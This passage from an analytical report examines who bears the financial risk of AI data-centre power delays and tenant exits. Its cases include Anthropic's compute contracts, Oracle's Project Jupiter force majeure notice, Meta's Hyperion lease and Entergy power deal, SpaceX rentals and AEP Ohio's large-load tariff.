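| Arrangement | Buildings and power: $86 million | Chips: $184 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract, billed on delivery | The provider, or the provider's landlord | The provider |
| Cloud contract with a minimum that does not fall | The provider, but the AI company's minimum payments help to cover it | The same |
| Building lease with rent from the day the power is on, chips leased separately | The landlord | The AI company, if the chip lease has started |
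| Building lease with rent from a fixed date, chips leased separately | The AI company, through the rent | The AI company, if the chip lease has started |
| Ownership | The AI company | The AI company |

Under all of these arrangements, the AI company loses the use of the computers. Six months' use of this campus would be worth roughly $0.9 billion, excluding electricity and profit. This estimate spreads the cost of the chips over five years and the buildings over twenty, adds a year's interest at the same rate, and halves the total. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, the lost use would correspond to about $1.9 billion of revenue.

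This estimate is crude because about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing goes to training, research and internal use, and one more campus might earn more or less than the average. But Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more computing than it has, and that the short-term capacity it buys to fill gaps typically costs more. The lost revenue is likely to be several times the $270 million in interest, so an AI company should care less about which party pays the interest than about whether its supplier can find other machines. A landlord with one building can't do that, however generous its penalty clause, but a cloud company with dozens of sites might be able to.

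### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and later amended, is the best public evidence of what an AI company agrees to. The terms vary a good deal between suppliers. The table shows the terms relevant to late delivery, as Tom's Hardware reports them from the October filing.

| Supplier | Amount | What Anthropic can do if capacity is late |
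|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | Leave only if Google commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Leave only if Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Drop the blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | Pay only for capacity it has received and accepted; in limited cases, leave over missed delivery targets |
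| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Leave over missed delivery milestones |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | An estimated $125–150 billion, for delivery in 2028–2031 | Pay according to the capacity the suppliers make available |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion in rent, on five-year leases | Nothing, unless one side defaults |

The contracts with the neoclouds protect Anthropic best. If Nscale's building has no power, Nscale cannot deliver the machines, and Anthropic owes nothing for them. Either party can cancel $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building in time, which suggests they recognised that the building might fall through. SpaceX's contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, is easier still to end, since either side can do so on 90 days' notice after the initial periods.

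The Google and Amazon contracts are harder to interpret. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story about an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus, puts the minimums Anthropic must pay "regardless of usage" at $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. The prospectus says of Google, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". Similar terms apply to Amazon.

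Those words cover what happens if Anthropic has too few customers, but not what happens if Google has too few working data centres. A long enough delay might count as a material breach, but Anthropic's remedy would then be to end the contract, which is little help to a company short of computing. Anthropic says it pays for and records its computing costs "as compute becomes available to us", so it probably doesn't pay month by month for machines it doesn't yet have. It could still owe something later, when Google adds up the total.

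The cost of a delay may depend on whether Google's minimum applies each year or only to the whole term. Spread evenly, the minimum is about $16 billion a year. If Anthropic has to meet a target every year, a campus that opens six months late in 2027 could leave it short that year. If it only has to reach $114.5 billion by July 2033, it has years to catch up and the delay may cost it nothing under the minimum.

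The figures that newspapers published for these commitments range from about $450 billion to more than $900 billion, because they count different things at different dates:

- $518 billion is the Reuters total from the confidential draft. The six amounts in the Reuters story, for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and the chipmaker AMD, add up to it. About 80 per cent is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which matches the share of the first four.
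- About $450 billion is the Wall Street Journal's figure for cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, which thezvi quotes. The Journal reported that most of these could not be cancelled.
- $542–567 billion comes from Fortune by way of UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. It combines $417 billion of agreements with the $125–150 billion of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031.
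- $782–807 billion is Tom's Hardware's own sum of every deal the October filing names. It adds minimums to maximums and estimates. MarketWatch also arrived at up to $807 billion, and IBTimes UK warns against treating that number as a fixed liability.
- $900.9 billion is the figure from a later version of the prospectus for long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. About half falls due by the end of 2030. A further $150–175 billion has no fixed dollar commitment.

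None of these shows how much Anthropic would owe if the power were late. The Reuters figure of 80 per cent is the most likely to mislead, because it covers what Anthropic owes whether or not it uses a data centre, and Anthropic may not owe that sum if the data centre hasn't been built.

Anthropic needs computing capacity and customers to arrive together because the estimated annual cost of its largest deals exceeds its current revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot serve its customers if capacity comes late, and pays for idle machines if capacity comes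 on time but customers don't. A late power connection might help a company that had ordered too much, if its payments were delayed too.

### Project Jupiter

OpenAI has published no comparable prospectus. Its largest known computing contract is a $300 billion agreement with Oracle. The clearest evidence of how delay works under that agreement comes from a campus in New Mexico, where the power supply is uncertain and Oracle has commitments to both its landlord and OpenAI.

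Project Jupiter is a 1,400-acre campus near Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico. Oracle is developing it for OpenAI and is the main tenant. The developer and landlord is a unit of Blue Owl, an investment firm that also owns the data-centre developer Stack Infrastructure. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project, and a group of banks has reportedly lent $18 billion. The campus is planned to open in 2028 with 2.45 gigawatts (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*).

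The campus will make almost all its own electricity. Oracle first planned gas turbines and diesel generators, then replaced them with fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which produce electricity from natural gas without burning it. In *We've overhauled Project Jupiter's power plan* (2026), Oracle promises to pay for the power and describes the only grid connection as a small, residential-scale substation. That should keep the cost of the campus's power off New Mexico households' electricity bills. It also means that no utility is responsible for supplying the campus, which depends on a gas pipeline that the company Energy Transfer is building and on an air-quality permit for the fuel cells.

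The pipeline fell behind schedule, and opponents challenged the permits in court. On 24 September 2026, news came out that Oracle had sent Blue Owl's unit a force majeure notice. Bloomberg had reported that Oracle wanted to delay payments if the campus missed its opening date. Oracle was not trying to leave the lease. *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays*, another Reuters story, carried by CNA, reports, based on one person familiar with the matter, that Oracle is responsible for securing the power and cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances.

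Oracle therefore keeps paying even without power. The Reuters source said that Oracle was responsible for the debt costs and that a successful notice would only prolong the period in which it pays Blue Owl a lower, development-stage rent. Blue Owl would still collect the full rent for as many years as planned, but later. The Wall Street Journal similarly reported, according to *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms* (Mark, 2026), that the lease has "hell-or-high-water" terms, which oblige Oracle to pay rent whether or not the site has power. Both accounts can be true if Oracle must pay the debt costs and the lower rent unconditionally, and the notice affects only when the full rent begins.

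The sum Oracle could postpone looks small beside what it must keep paying. Blue Owl earns 9 per cent a year on its $3 billion during development, or $270 million, and expects about 11 per cent after completion, or $330 million. The notice would therefore postpone about $60 million a year, plus any loan repayments included in the full rent. Interest on the $18 billion of bank loans would be nearly $1.2 billion a year at the Hyperion rate. The banks may have lent only part of the money so far, and at a different rate, but the postponed sum would still look small even if both assumptions were quite far off.

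Blue Owl told Bloomberg that the notice "does not change the financial commitments" to the project, and Oracle told CNBC that the project "remains on our planned schedule". The schedule has since become harder to believe. In October Oracle and Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the company building the power system, proposed capping the fuel cells' output, which they said would cut permitted emissions by about 35 per cent. Lawyers for the state's Environment Department replied that an application with such late revisions was "not ready for primetime".

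In November Yucca gave up its right to a decision by the 23rd. Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* describes this as a way to avoid a denial that might have forced Yucca to start again. Yucca and the department also asked to cancel a public hearing due to open on 7 December. The department could not estimate when it would finish its review, and the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause large data-centre development on her first day in office. Construction went ahead because the buildings don't need the permit, and they now stand without electricity, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026).

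Oracle's own decisions weaken its argument for force majeure. It does not control the slow pipeline company or the slow regulator, but it chose the on-site power plant, replaced the design once and then revised the replacement during the review. A landlord could argue that Oracle caused part of the delay. Blue Owl has shown no public sign of wanting to do so, perhaps because it loses little by waiting.

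OpenAI is better placed than Oracle, at least financially, because it has no lease with Blue Owl and no duty to find the power. An analyst at KeyBanc said investors feared Oracle would have to wait longer to record some of its contracted revenue. That is consistent with OpenAI paying for computing after Oracle delivers it, but doesn't prove it, because accounting rules would normally make Oracle wait for delivery before recording the revenue even if OpenAI had paid in advance.

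But OpenAI depends on Oracle's ability to keep paying for buildings that earn nothing. In the quarter before the notice, Oracle spent $5 billion more cash than it generated. Hindustan Times' *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit* reported in April that lenders had already balked at financing an expansion of the Abilene campus in Texas with Oracle as the tenant, and that the developer, Crusoe, leased it to Microsoft instead. The earlier account of Abilene, that OpenAI was put off because power was a year away, may also be true. In either case, OpenAI had signed nothing that guaranteed it the machines.

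### What Anthropic takes on by leasing directly

Anthropic is moving partway towards Oracle's position. UA.News reports that under a strategy the company calls Anthropic Direct, outside partners provide the land and power and run the data centre, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity it needs. This makes Anthropic less dependent on its competitors and may save money, since a cloud company presumably charges for carrying the risk of delay.

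Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that Anthropic announced in August 2026 with the investment manager Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, fits the description. It will build and operate data centres, at first mainly in the United States, and lease them to Anthropic as the anchor tenant under long-term agreements (Macquarie, 2026). Anthropic's lease from TeraWulf in Kentucky is similar. It runs for twenty years, and TeraWulf will hand over the campus in stages during 2027 and 2028, according to company filings that capefearadvisors examined.

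Under these arrangements, the partner is responsible for finding the power, whereas at Project Jupiter the tenant was. That doesn't decide who pays for a delay. Even if the landlord negotiates with the utility, the lease can still start the rent on a fixed date, and lenders will press for that.

The larger new risk is that the chips and the building come under separate contracts. If a cloud provider has chips but no power, the provider is responsible for the problem and the customer can wait. Under Anthropic Direct, the chips leased from Broadcom may arrive on time while the building is six months late, without either supplier breaking its promise. Once all the Broadcom leases are running, the $161.2 billion of rent averages about $32 billion a year. If a tenth of those chips sat without electricity for six months, Anthropic would pay about $1.6 billion for chips it couldn't use, assuming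 the rent starts when they arrive. UA.News puts the rent at $125.2 billion, which would lower the loss to about $1.3 billion.

That assumption is probably close to true, given who financed the chips. One vehicle that bought Google-designed chips to lease to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, capefearadvisors found. The vehicle has little income other than Anthropic's rent. Its lenders have no connection with TeraWulf's substation or Theseus's building permits, and would be unlikely to agree to wait for them.

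The building lease also runs much longer than the chip lease. If power comes a year late to a twenty-year building lease, the parties can move the start date and still have twenty years. The same delay is a fifth of a five-year chip lease, and competitors may be installing the next generation of chips by the time the power comes on.

Anthropic can limit the damage. It uses chips from several makers and has software that spreads work across them. Forkast argues that no single landlord, cloud provider or hardware vendor now controls Anthropic's bottleneck. If one building is late, Anthropic could send the chips to another with power and suitable cooling, or shift the work to rented cloud machines. This works best when Anthropic has spare capacity, which it currently lacks. Its prospectus warned investors that permits, lawsuits or supply problems could delay power connections.

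Direct leasing might still be the better choice for Anthropic. Choosing its own partners might get it power sooner, and if Anthropic is right that computing will stay scarce, the revenue from getting a campus sooner is worth far more than occasional rent on idle chips. But it would give up some of the protection that made renting attractive and take on a cost that its cloud suppliers used to absorb.

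### The terms that would settle the question

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes down to a few clauses that the companies have not disclosed.

- Google and Amazon. Does Anthropic's minimum fall when the supplier is late, and does the supplier measure it each year or over the whole contract? If it falls, these are ordinary promises to buy, and late power is the supplier's loss. If it doesn't, Anthropic carries part of the risk on about $225 billion of spending.
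- The chip leases. Does rent begin when the chips leave the factory, when they are in the racks, or when they have power? In the 200-megawatt example, the answer decides who bears $184 million of interest in six months, and the ageing on top.
- The building leases from TeraWulf and Theseus. Does the rent wait for the power? If not, the tenant's position depends on any cap on its rent reduction and on whether a late utility counts as force majeure for the landlord. A landlord that can plead force majeure for a slow substation has promised very little about power.
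- Oracle and OpenAI. Does OpenAI pay anything before Oracle delivers, and does Oracle owe it compensation or substitute machines if Project Jupiter misses 2028? OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share listing of its own, and a public prospectus would be the likeliest place to find out.

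## Who can leave, and who guarantees what is left?

Once the power is on, the risk is that the user leaves before it has repaid everyone who built for it. AI companies and hyperscalers now commit to stay for much less time than it takes to pay off the buildings and power plants that serve them. Financially stronger companies guarantee part of the difference. Lenders have obtained the strongest guarantees and utilities weaker ones, and a utility's other customers may have to pay any costs that remain when the last contract ends.

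### How long each promise lasts

Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The campus will have about 2 gigawatts of AI computing at first and possibly more than 5 later, according to Bisnow. In October 2025 Meta sold 80 per cent of it to funds managed by Blue Owl, the investment firm that is also the landlord at Project Jupiter. The resulting joint venture, Beignet, raised $27 billion of debt, which Van Nieuwerburgh puts at about 90 per cent of the project's value. Beignet owns the campus through Laidley LLC, and Meta will rent it back.

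Meta (2025) outlined the leases and the guarantee. The terms of the power contract appear in the *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), which the environmental law group Earthjustice filed for two organisations that oppose the deal.

| Commitment | Who is bound | Length | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's first lease | Meta, to the joint venture | 4 years from June 2029 | 2033 |
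| All five leases, if Meta keeps renewing | Meta, to the joint venture | 20 years | 2049 |
| Residual value guarantee | Meta, to the joint venture | First 16 years of operation | 2045 |
| Bonds | The joint venture, to its lenders | About 24 years | 2049 |
| Electricity service agreement | Laidley, to the utility Entergy Louisiana | 15 years | 2041 |
| The same agreement with three extensions | Laidley, to Entergy Louisiana | Up to 30 years | 2056 |
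| Three gas plants | Entergy, which recovers the cost through its rates | 30 years | About 2058 |

The table assumes that the electricity agreement starts in December 2026, as Entergy expected in February, and that the plants open at the end of 2028.

Hyperion has no computing contract because Meta will use the machines itself. If Meta rented them out on the terms SpaceX offers in Memphis, the customer could leave with 90 days' notice, but the power plants would still take 30 years to pay off.

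Leases for large data centres used to run for 10 to 15 years. AI chips last only four to six years, so tenants now ask for shorter leases with options to renew, according to *Moody's flags $662 billion risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a summary of a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's. Lenders would not provide $27 billion for 24 years against a four-year lease alone, so Meta had to offer them something else.

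### What Meta promised the lenders

At each renewal, Meta can give up one or more parts of the campus. The joint venture then offers those parts for sale, and Meta makes up the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. Meta's commitment under the initial leases is about $12.3 billion, and the agreed minimum for the whole campus is $28 billion.

If Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, the minimum is still $28 billion, and a buyer pays $16 billion, Meta owes the joint venture the remaining $12 billion. The joint venture uses the combined $28 billion to repay the bondholders and then Blue Owl. Meta's payment is capped, so the investors could still lose money if the campus were worth very little.

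Meta can leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045, which matches the guarantee's 16-year term. If it renews in 2045, it must pay rent until the bonds mature in 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that Meta is certain to owe either the rent or the guarantee, although American accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet for now.

Meta made the lenders two further promises, according to the financial blogger findvalue23, in *Study*. It will pay full rent even if construction is late, getting the money back gradually as credits, and it will cover building costs beyond 105 per cent of the budget. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself, but they yield 6.58 per cent, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds. Meta pays that through its rent,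 in return for the right to leave and less debt on its balance sheet.

Entergy is not a party to these arrangements. If Meta leaves, the guarantee money goes to the joint venture, whose bondholders and owners expect to be paid from it. Catherine Kunkel, a witness for the groups Earthjustice represents, said it was unclear whether Entergy's claim for an early-exit payment would rank ahead of the bonds.

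### What Meta promised the utility

Meta created Laidley, the customer of record, in 2024 to hold this project, and it has no other business. The state's regulator, the Louisiana Public Service Commission, voted four to one on 20 August 2025 to approve the plan to serve Laidley. According to its *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025), the commission accepted a settlement that Entergy had reached with the commission's staff, the Sierra Club, Walmart and a renewable-energy association.

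The decision allowed Entergy to build three gas plants totaling 2,262 megawatts, plus transmission lines. It did not cover the text of the electricity agreement, which, according to Earthjustice, does not need the commission's approval. S&P Global reports that Laidley's minimum bills cover the full cost of the three plants while the agreement lasts. The fee for leaving early does not cover the whole project, because Entergy and the commission's staff could not get Meta to agree to that.

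Blue Owl and Meta created Beignet, which registered as a company in Delaware on the day of the vote and took over Laidley two months later. Earthjustice asked the commission to investigate, arguing that Meta, which had signed a "parent guaranty", was no longer Laidley's parent and could now leave after four years instead of 15.

At a Louisiana Public Service Commission meeting in February 2026, Earthjustice's lawyer, Susan Miller, said that the guarantee on file covered only Laidley's contributions towards construction and did not mention the electricity agreement (*LPSC B&E Open Session*, 2026). Entergy conceded this, and its vice-president Larry Hand explained that Meta delivers guarantees in stages. The early ones cover the difference between what Entergy has spent or committed and what Laidley has paid in cash. Meta had raised the amount in January, and Hand thought that Entergy now held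 several hundred million dollars more protection than it needed. Entergy will not supply power until Meta delivers a larger guarantee that covers the electricity agreement itself.

Entergy's lawyer answered the other objections by pointing to the guarantee's text. Apart from the title, nothing in it requires Meta to be Laidley's parent, and it remains in force even if Laidley dissolves. The commission's staff had seen a New York law firm's opinion that the guarantee was enforceable, but it dated from before the vote and so could not have considered the Blue Owl sale. Miller wanted a new opinion. Hand also said he had learned of Blue Owl's role from the news.

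The commission took no action. Davante Lewis, who had cast the only vote against the plan, still had questions about Blue Owl but thought the guarantee offered significant protection, and he was probably right. Meta's right to end its lease in 2033 does not release Laidley, which owes Entergy the minimum bills until 2041. But if Meta leaves, Laidley may have no rent to pay them with. Entergy's protection then depends on the last guarantee, particularly its cap, which is supposed to match what Laidley owes. As of the February meeting, service was due to begin in December 2026.

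The commission's staff also argued that if Entergy failed to collect a guarantee, its shareholders would pay, because the settlement requires it to manage the contracts prudently. That covers negligence by Entergy, but not the ordinary expiry of a contract. Logan Burke, who directs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, one of the groups behind the motion, adds that regulators very rarely refuse to let a utility recover what it has spent on a plant.

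### What remains in 2041

Since the vote, the cost of Waterford 5, one of the three plants, has risen to $1.755 billion, 63 per cent above the original estimate, according to WWNO's *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (2026). The other two have become slightly cheaper, and together the three will cost about $4 billion.

If Entergy recovers this evenly over 30 years from the end of 2028, 13 years will have passed when the agreement ends in 2041:

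cost still to recover = $4 billion × 17/30 = about $2.3 billion

The increase since approval accounts for about $0.3 billion of that. If Laidley used all three extensions, less than $0.3 billion would be left in 2056. Any upfront payments by Laidley towards the plants would reduce both totals.

Burke says that Meta has agreed to pay the higher cost during the 15 years, and that other customers bear the risk afterwards. The commission declined to cap the plants' cost. So after 2041, Entergy's customers have no protection for the power plants comparable to that of Beignet's lenders. Meta has promised those lenders that it will cover building costs above 105 per cent of the budget for as long as they need it. Entergy's customers would also pay for at least $470 million of other infrastructure, including a transmission line that WWNO now puts at $363.5 million.

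Households will not necessarily lose $2.3 billion, because Entergy's customers lose only if Laidley leaves and nobody else needs that much power. The plants will still work in 2041, and if Entergy needs them for other customers, those customers will be paying for electricity they use. In the meantime, Meta will contribute to shared costs such as repairing the grid after hurricanes.

Entergy wants to build seven more gas plants beside the first project, and the Louisiana Public Service Commission is due to vote on the plan on 16 December 2026. Cost estimates range from $12.9 billion, in Biz New Orleans' *Entergy Reports 35% Increase in Quarterly Earnings*, to $21.37 billion, in WWNO's report. The customer this time is a company called Evest (Louisiana Public Service Commission 2026, transcript of an August meeting), so the guarantees have to be negotiated again.

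The Sierra Club signed the 2025 settlement, but its witness has warned that the new one could leave other customers paying for plants after the contract ends. When opponents tried to find out how much electricity the campus will really need, an administrative judge ordered Meta to hand over its evidence, but the commission overruled her, according to *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026), an article in The Lens by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a party to the case. Groups have now asked a court to stop the December vote (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

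### Tenants who can leave in 90 days

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI and its Memphis data centres in 2026, rents out computing on much shorter terms. It first disclosed in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

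Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged their deal. Anthropic's prospectus describes two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other, so they could end as early as April and May 2027. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

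Anthropic's two agreements could be worth up to $120.5 billion, but after the initial periods SpaceX can count only on rent for the notice period, or about $9.3 billion at full delivery. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would keep the buildings, the turbines and the debts, including a five-year lease on Nvidia chips that a financing vehicle bought for xAI in a $20 billion deal. SpaceX therefore carries most of the grid-related risk at these sites, which is probably what a renter wants.

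Anthropic faces a different risk, because SpaceX also trains its own models and could take the machines back. Anthropic would then have three months to replace more than 300 megawatts of computing.

### Borrowed credit, and what happens if a lab fails

AI companies without a strong credit rating often rely on another company's. In the simplest case, the stronger company signs the lease. In October 2025, banks prepared $38 billion of loans for two data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that the developer Vantage is building for Oracle to use in its work for OpenAI. The lenders expect Oracle's rent to repay them, whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle.

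A supplier can also guarantee debt. Broadcom guarantees most of the borrowing of one financing vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic, partly to sell chips.

xAI's chip deal shows what borrowing costs without such help. Its lenders can claim the chips but not xAI's other assets, and findvalue23 puts the yield on the debt at about 12.5 per cent, nearly twice the yield on the Hyperion bonds. Credit explains only part of the difference, since chips also lose their value faster than buildings and power equipment.

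A lab's failure would affect each layer differently.

| Layer | Who loses first if the lab stops paying | What they can fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing contract, such as OpenAI's with Oracle | Oracle, which still owes rent to its landlords | Other customers for the machines |
| Short-notice rental, such as Anthropic's from SpaceX | SpaceX | Other customers, or its own use |
| Chip lease, such as Anthropic's through Broadcom | The financing vehicle and its lenders | The chips, and Broadcom's guarantee |
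| Building lease in the lab's own name, such as Anthropic's from TeraWulf | The landlord, then its lenders | A new tenant, and any guarantee from a stronger company |
| Power contract | Nobody at first, if a landlord or cloud company signed it and can still pay | Collateral, then the utility's shareholders or customers |

The table shows why a utility may prefer Oracle's subsidiary to OpenAI as its customer. If a lab goes bankrupt, the cloud company it rents from must still pay for electricity, or at least the minimum bill. If the lab signed the lease and the power contract itself, its bankruptcy directly affects the landlord and the utility.

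But the companies that guarantee labs' obligations also depend on the labs. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that hyperscalers sell much of their computing to a few AI developers, so a fall in demand for AI could hurt the developers, then the hyperscalers, then the investors who own the buildings. Broadcom would have to honour its guarantee in the same slump that cut its chip sales. A guarantee from a company with little stake in AI would be safer, but such companies have less reason to offer one.

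According to Moody's, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to $969 billion of future lease payments at the end of 2025, of which $662 billion was for data-centre leases that had not yet begun. That $662 billion equals 113 per cent of the companies' debt as Moody's calculates it, and will appear on their balance sheets only as landlords finish the buildings. One of the Moody's analysts stressed that the companies had not avoided a liability, since they had not yet received what they were paying for.

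The total may understate what they will eventually pay. A company counts a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew (a probability above roughly 70 per cent), and a residual value guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. A company that expects to renew, but isn't reasonably certain to, can leave out both. Meta recorded nothing for its $28 billion guarantee. These leases reassure landlords and lenders but don't commit the tenant to the utility, since a hyperscaler can owe 15 years of rent on a building whose power contract is in another company's name.

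### Will somebody else move in?

Landlords counter that computing is so scarce that another user will quickly take whatever one gives up. The best example is Colossus 1, a data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that xAI built for its own models and then rented entirely to Anthropic. Within weeks Anthropic was also renting newer machines at Colossus 2, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. In Abilene, Microsoft leased the expansion that Oracle and OpenAI did not take.

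SpaceX's request for a short lease supports the same view, since a landlord worried about being left with an empty building would have asked for a long lease. Bond investors seem to have been equally confident about Hyperion, since its bonds rose about 10 per cent in price soon after the sale.

A few deals in 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that one tenant can leave during a shortage without much harm. But nearly every AI company then wanted more computing than it could get, and a tenant is most likely to leave once the shortage has ended.

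Suppose ten campuses each have a one-in-ten chance of losing their tenant in a given year. If the tenants leave for unrelated reasons, five or more campuses lose theirs in the same year about once in 600 years. If the tenants leave only when a slump drives all of them out, all ten campuses lose theirs together one year in ten, when no new tenants are looking.

Van Nieuwerburgh gives a reason to expect something closer to the slump. Hyperscalers own many data centres and lease others. If demand for computing fell, they could move work from leased buildings into their own, so demand for leased space would fall faster than demand for computing. He also finds that the shares of data-centre property companies now move about as much as the whole stock market, up from half as much. Investors evidently no longer expect these buildings to hold their value in a downturn.

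Data centre buildings can become outdated too. An ordinary server rack used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, but a rack of current AI chips draws 80 to 120 or more, so many older data centres cannot house them without expensive rebuilding. Hyperion could have the same problem with newer chips before its bonds mature.

The site's size also makes it harder to re-let, because several companies could rent a 50-megawatt building but very few could take 2 gigawatts in a rural parish. The power plants would be easier to reuse, since anyone on the grid can use their electricity. A consultant to the commission said in February that generating capacity was becoming scarcer and more expensive, so the three approved plants might well find other customers. All ten would produce about 7.5 gigawatts, or six times what New Orleans needs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Louisiana would take much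 longer to absorb that much power.

A new tenant helps the utility only if its money goes toward paying the power contract. If Meta left Hyperion and another company rented the campus from Laidley, Laidley could go on paying Entergy. If a buyer took the buildings cheaply but did not take over Laidley's power contract, the bondholders would have the sale price and Meta's guarantee to them. Entergy would have a claim on a company with little left, plus whatever Meta had guaranteed for the electricity.

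## Do electricity tariffs reach the right party?

Entergy and Meta negotiated the power contract at Hyperion for a single customer. Many utilities now publish a large-load tariff instead, which sets standard prices and conditions for all very large electricity users. Such a tariff binds the company that signs the electricity contract, and sometimes a parent that guarantees its bills, but seldom an AI company that rents the machines or the building from the signer. This does little harm while the signer can pay or the utility holds enough security. Under AEP Ohio's tariff, one of the best known, the security can run out five years before the contract does.

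### The parts of a large-load tariff

Most of these tariffs combine some of the same eight terms. Navarro and Knoll (2026) explain most of these terms in *Large Load Tariffs and Load Forecasting*, written for the association of American utility regulators.

- The size threshold is the peak demand above which a customer has to use the tariff.
- A study fee pays the utility to work out which lines and substations a site would need.
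- The load ramp is the time, often four or five years, that a customer has to build up to its full demand.
- The contract length is the minimum time for which the customer must pay, usually between 5 and 20 years.
- The minimum demand charge makes the customer pay for a set share of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. Utilities charge large users for their highest demand in kilowatts as well as for their energy, because the highest demand decides how big the lines must be.
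- Collateral is cash, a bank's letter of credit or another company's guarantee, which the utility can claim if the customer stops paying.
- An exit fee is the price of leaving before the contract ends.
- Capacity reassignment lets a customer pass some of its reserved capacity to another one and so pay a smaller exit fee.

These terms depend on each other. Under a 12-year contract with no minimum charge, a customer could use nothing and pay almost nothing. A minimum charge without collateral is worth little if the customer goes bankrupt.

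Figures from Texas show why utilities want this protection. The state's grid operator found that large projects arrived 180 days late on average, and that operating data centres peaked at only 49.8 per cent of the megawatts their developers originally requested. A utility that built for the full request would have built about twice the capacity it needed.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reviewed 55 large-load tariffs in 2026 and identified 18 elements, Utility Dive (2026) reported. Eight are established, meaning more than two-thirds of tariffs had them before 2025. Five of those eight commit the customer to a minimum payment or period. Another five elements are spreading, including study fees, load ramps and exit fees. Four are stable, and only the rule that a tariff covers a particular type of customer, such as data centres, is in decline.

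Minimum contract terms have risen from typically 5 years in tariffs from before 2025 to 12 years in those proposed since then. The American Public Power Association (2026) describes these figures as medians, while Utility Dive calls them averages. Individual terms range from 5 years at Entergy Louisiana to a proposed 20 years at El Paso Electric. Size thresholds range from 0.3 to 150 megawatts.

### A 200-megawatt site in Ohio

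AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in March 2023 to study the demand it expected from them, according to the law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center*. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ended the freeze in July 2025. It approved a data-centre tariff that AEP Ohio had negotiated with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025).

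AEP Ohio's tariff applies to new data centres of more than 25 megawatts. A developer who wants 200 megawatts first pays $100,000 for a study, according to *Data Center Tariff*, a summary on the utility's website. The developer then signs a letter of agreement, and must reimburse everything AEP Ohio has spent on building for the project if it cancels or delays it by more than a year. That duty ends when the utility finishes the work, after which AEP Ohio relies on the electricity contract.

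The detailed terms of that contract are in the tariff book that AEP Ohio (2026) issued for September. For a site of more than 75 megawatts, the formula is

minimum demand = 57.5 MW + (contracted capacity − 75 MW), up to 85% of contracted capacity

For a 200-megawatt site, the first part gives 182.5 megawatts, so the cap applies and the minimum is 170 megawatts. The cap takes effect at about 117 megawatts. Smaller sites have a lower percentage minimum, which is 72.5 per cent for a 50-megawatt site.

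A data centre of this size would normally connect directly to high-voltage lines. AEP Ohio charges such customers $6.74 a month for each kilowatt of demand, plus fixed charges of $26,800:

170,000 kW × $6.74 + $26,800 = about $1.17 million a month

The customer gets up to four years to reach full demand, and its contract runs for eight years after that. A customer that is not creditworthy enough must also post collateral equal to half of all the minimum charges in the contract. The collateral falls by one year's charges for every year the customer pays on time. The table is based on a four-year ramp and constant rates, and leaves out some small surcharges.

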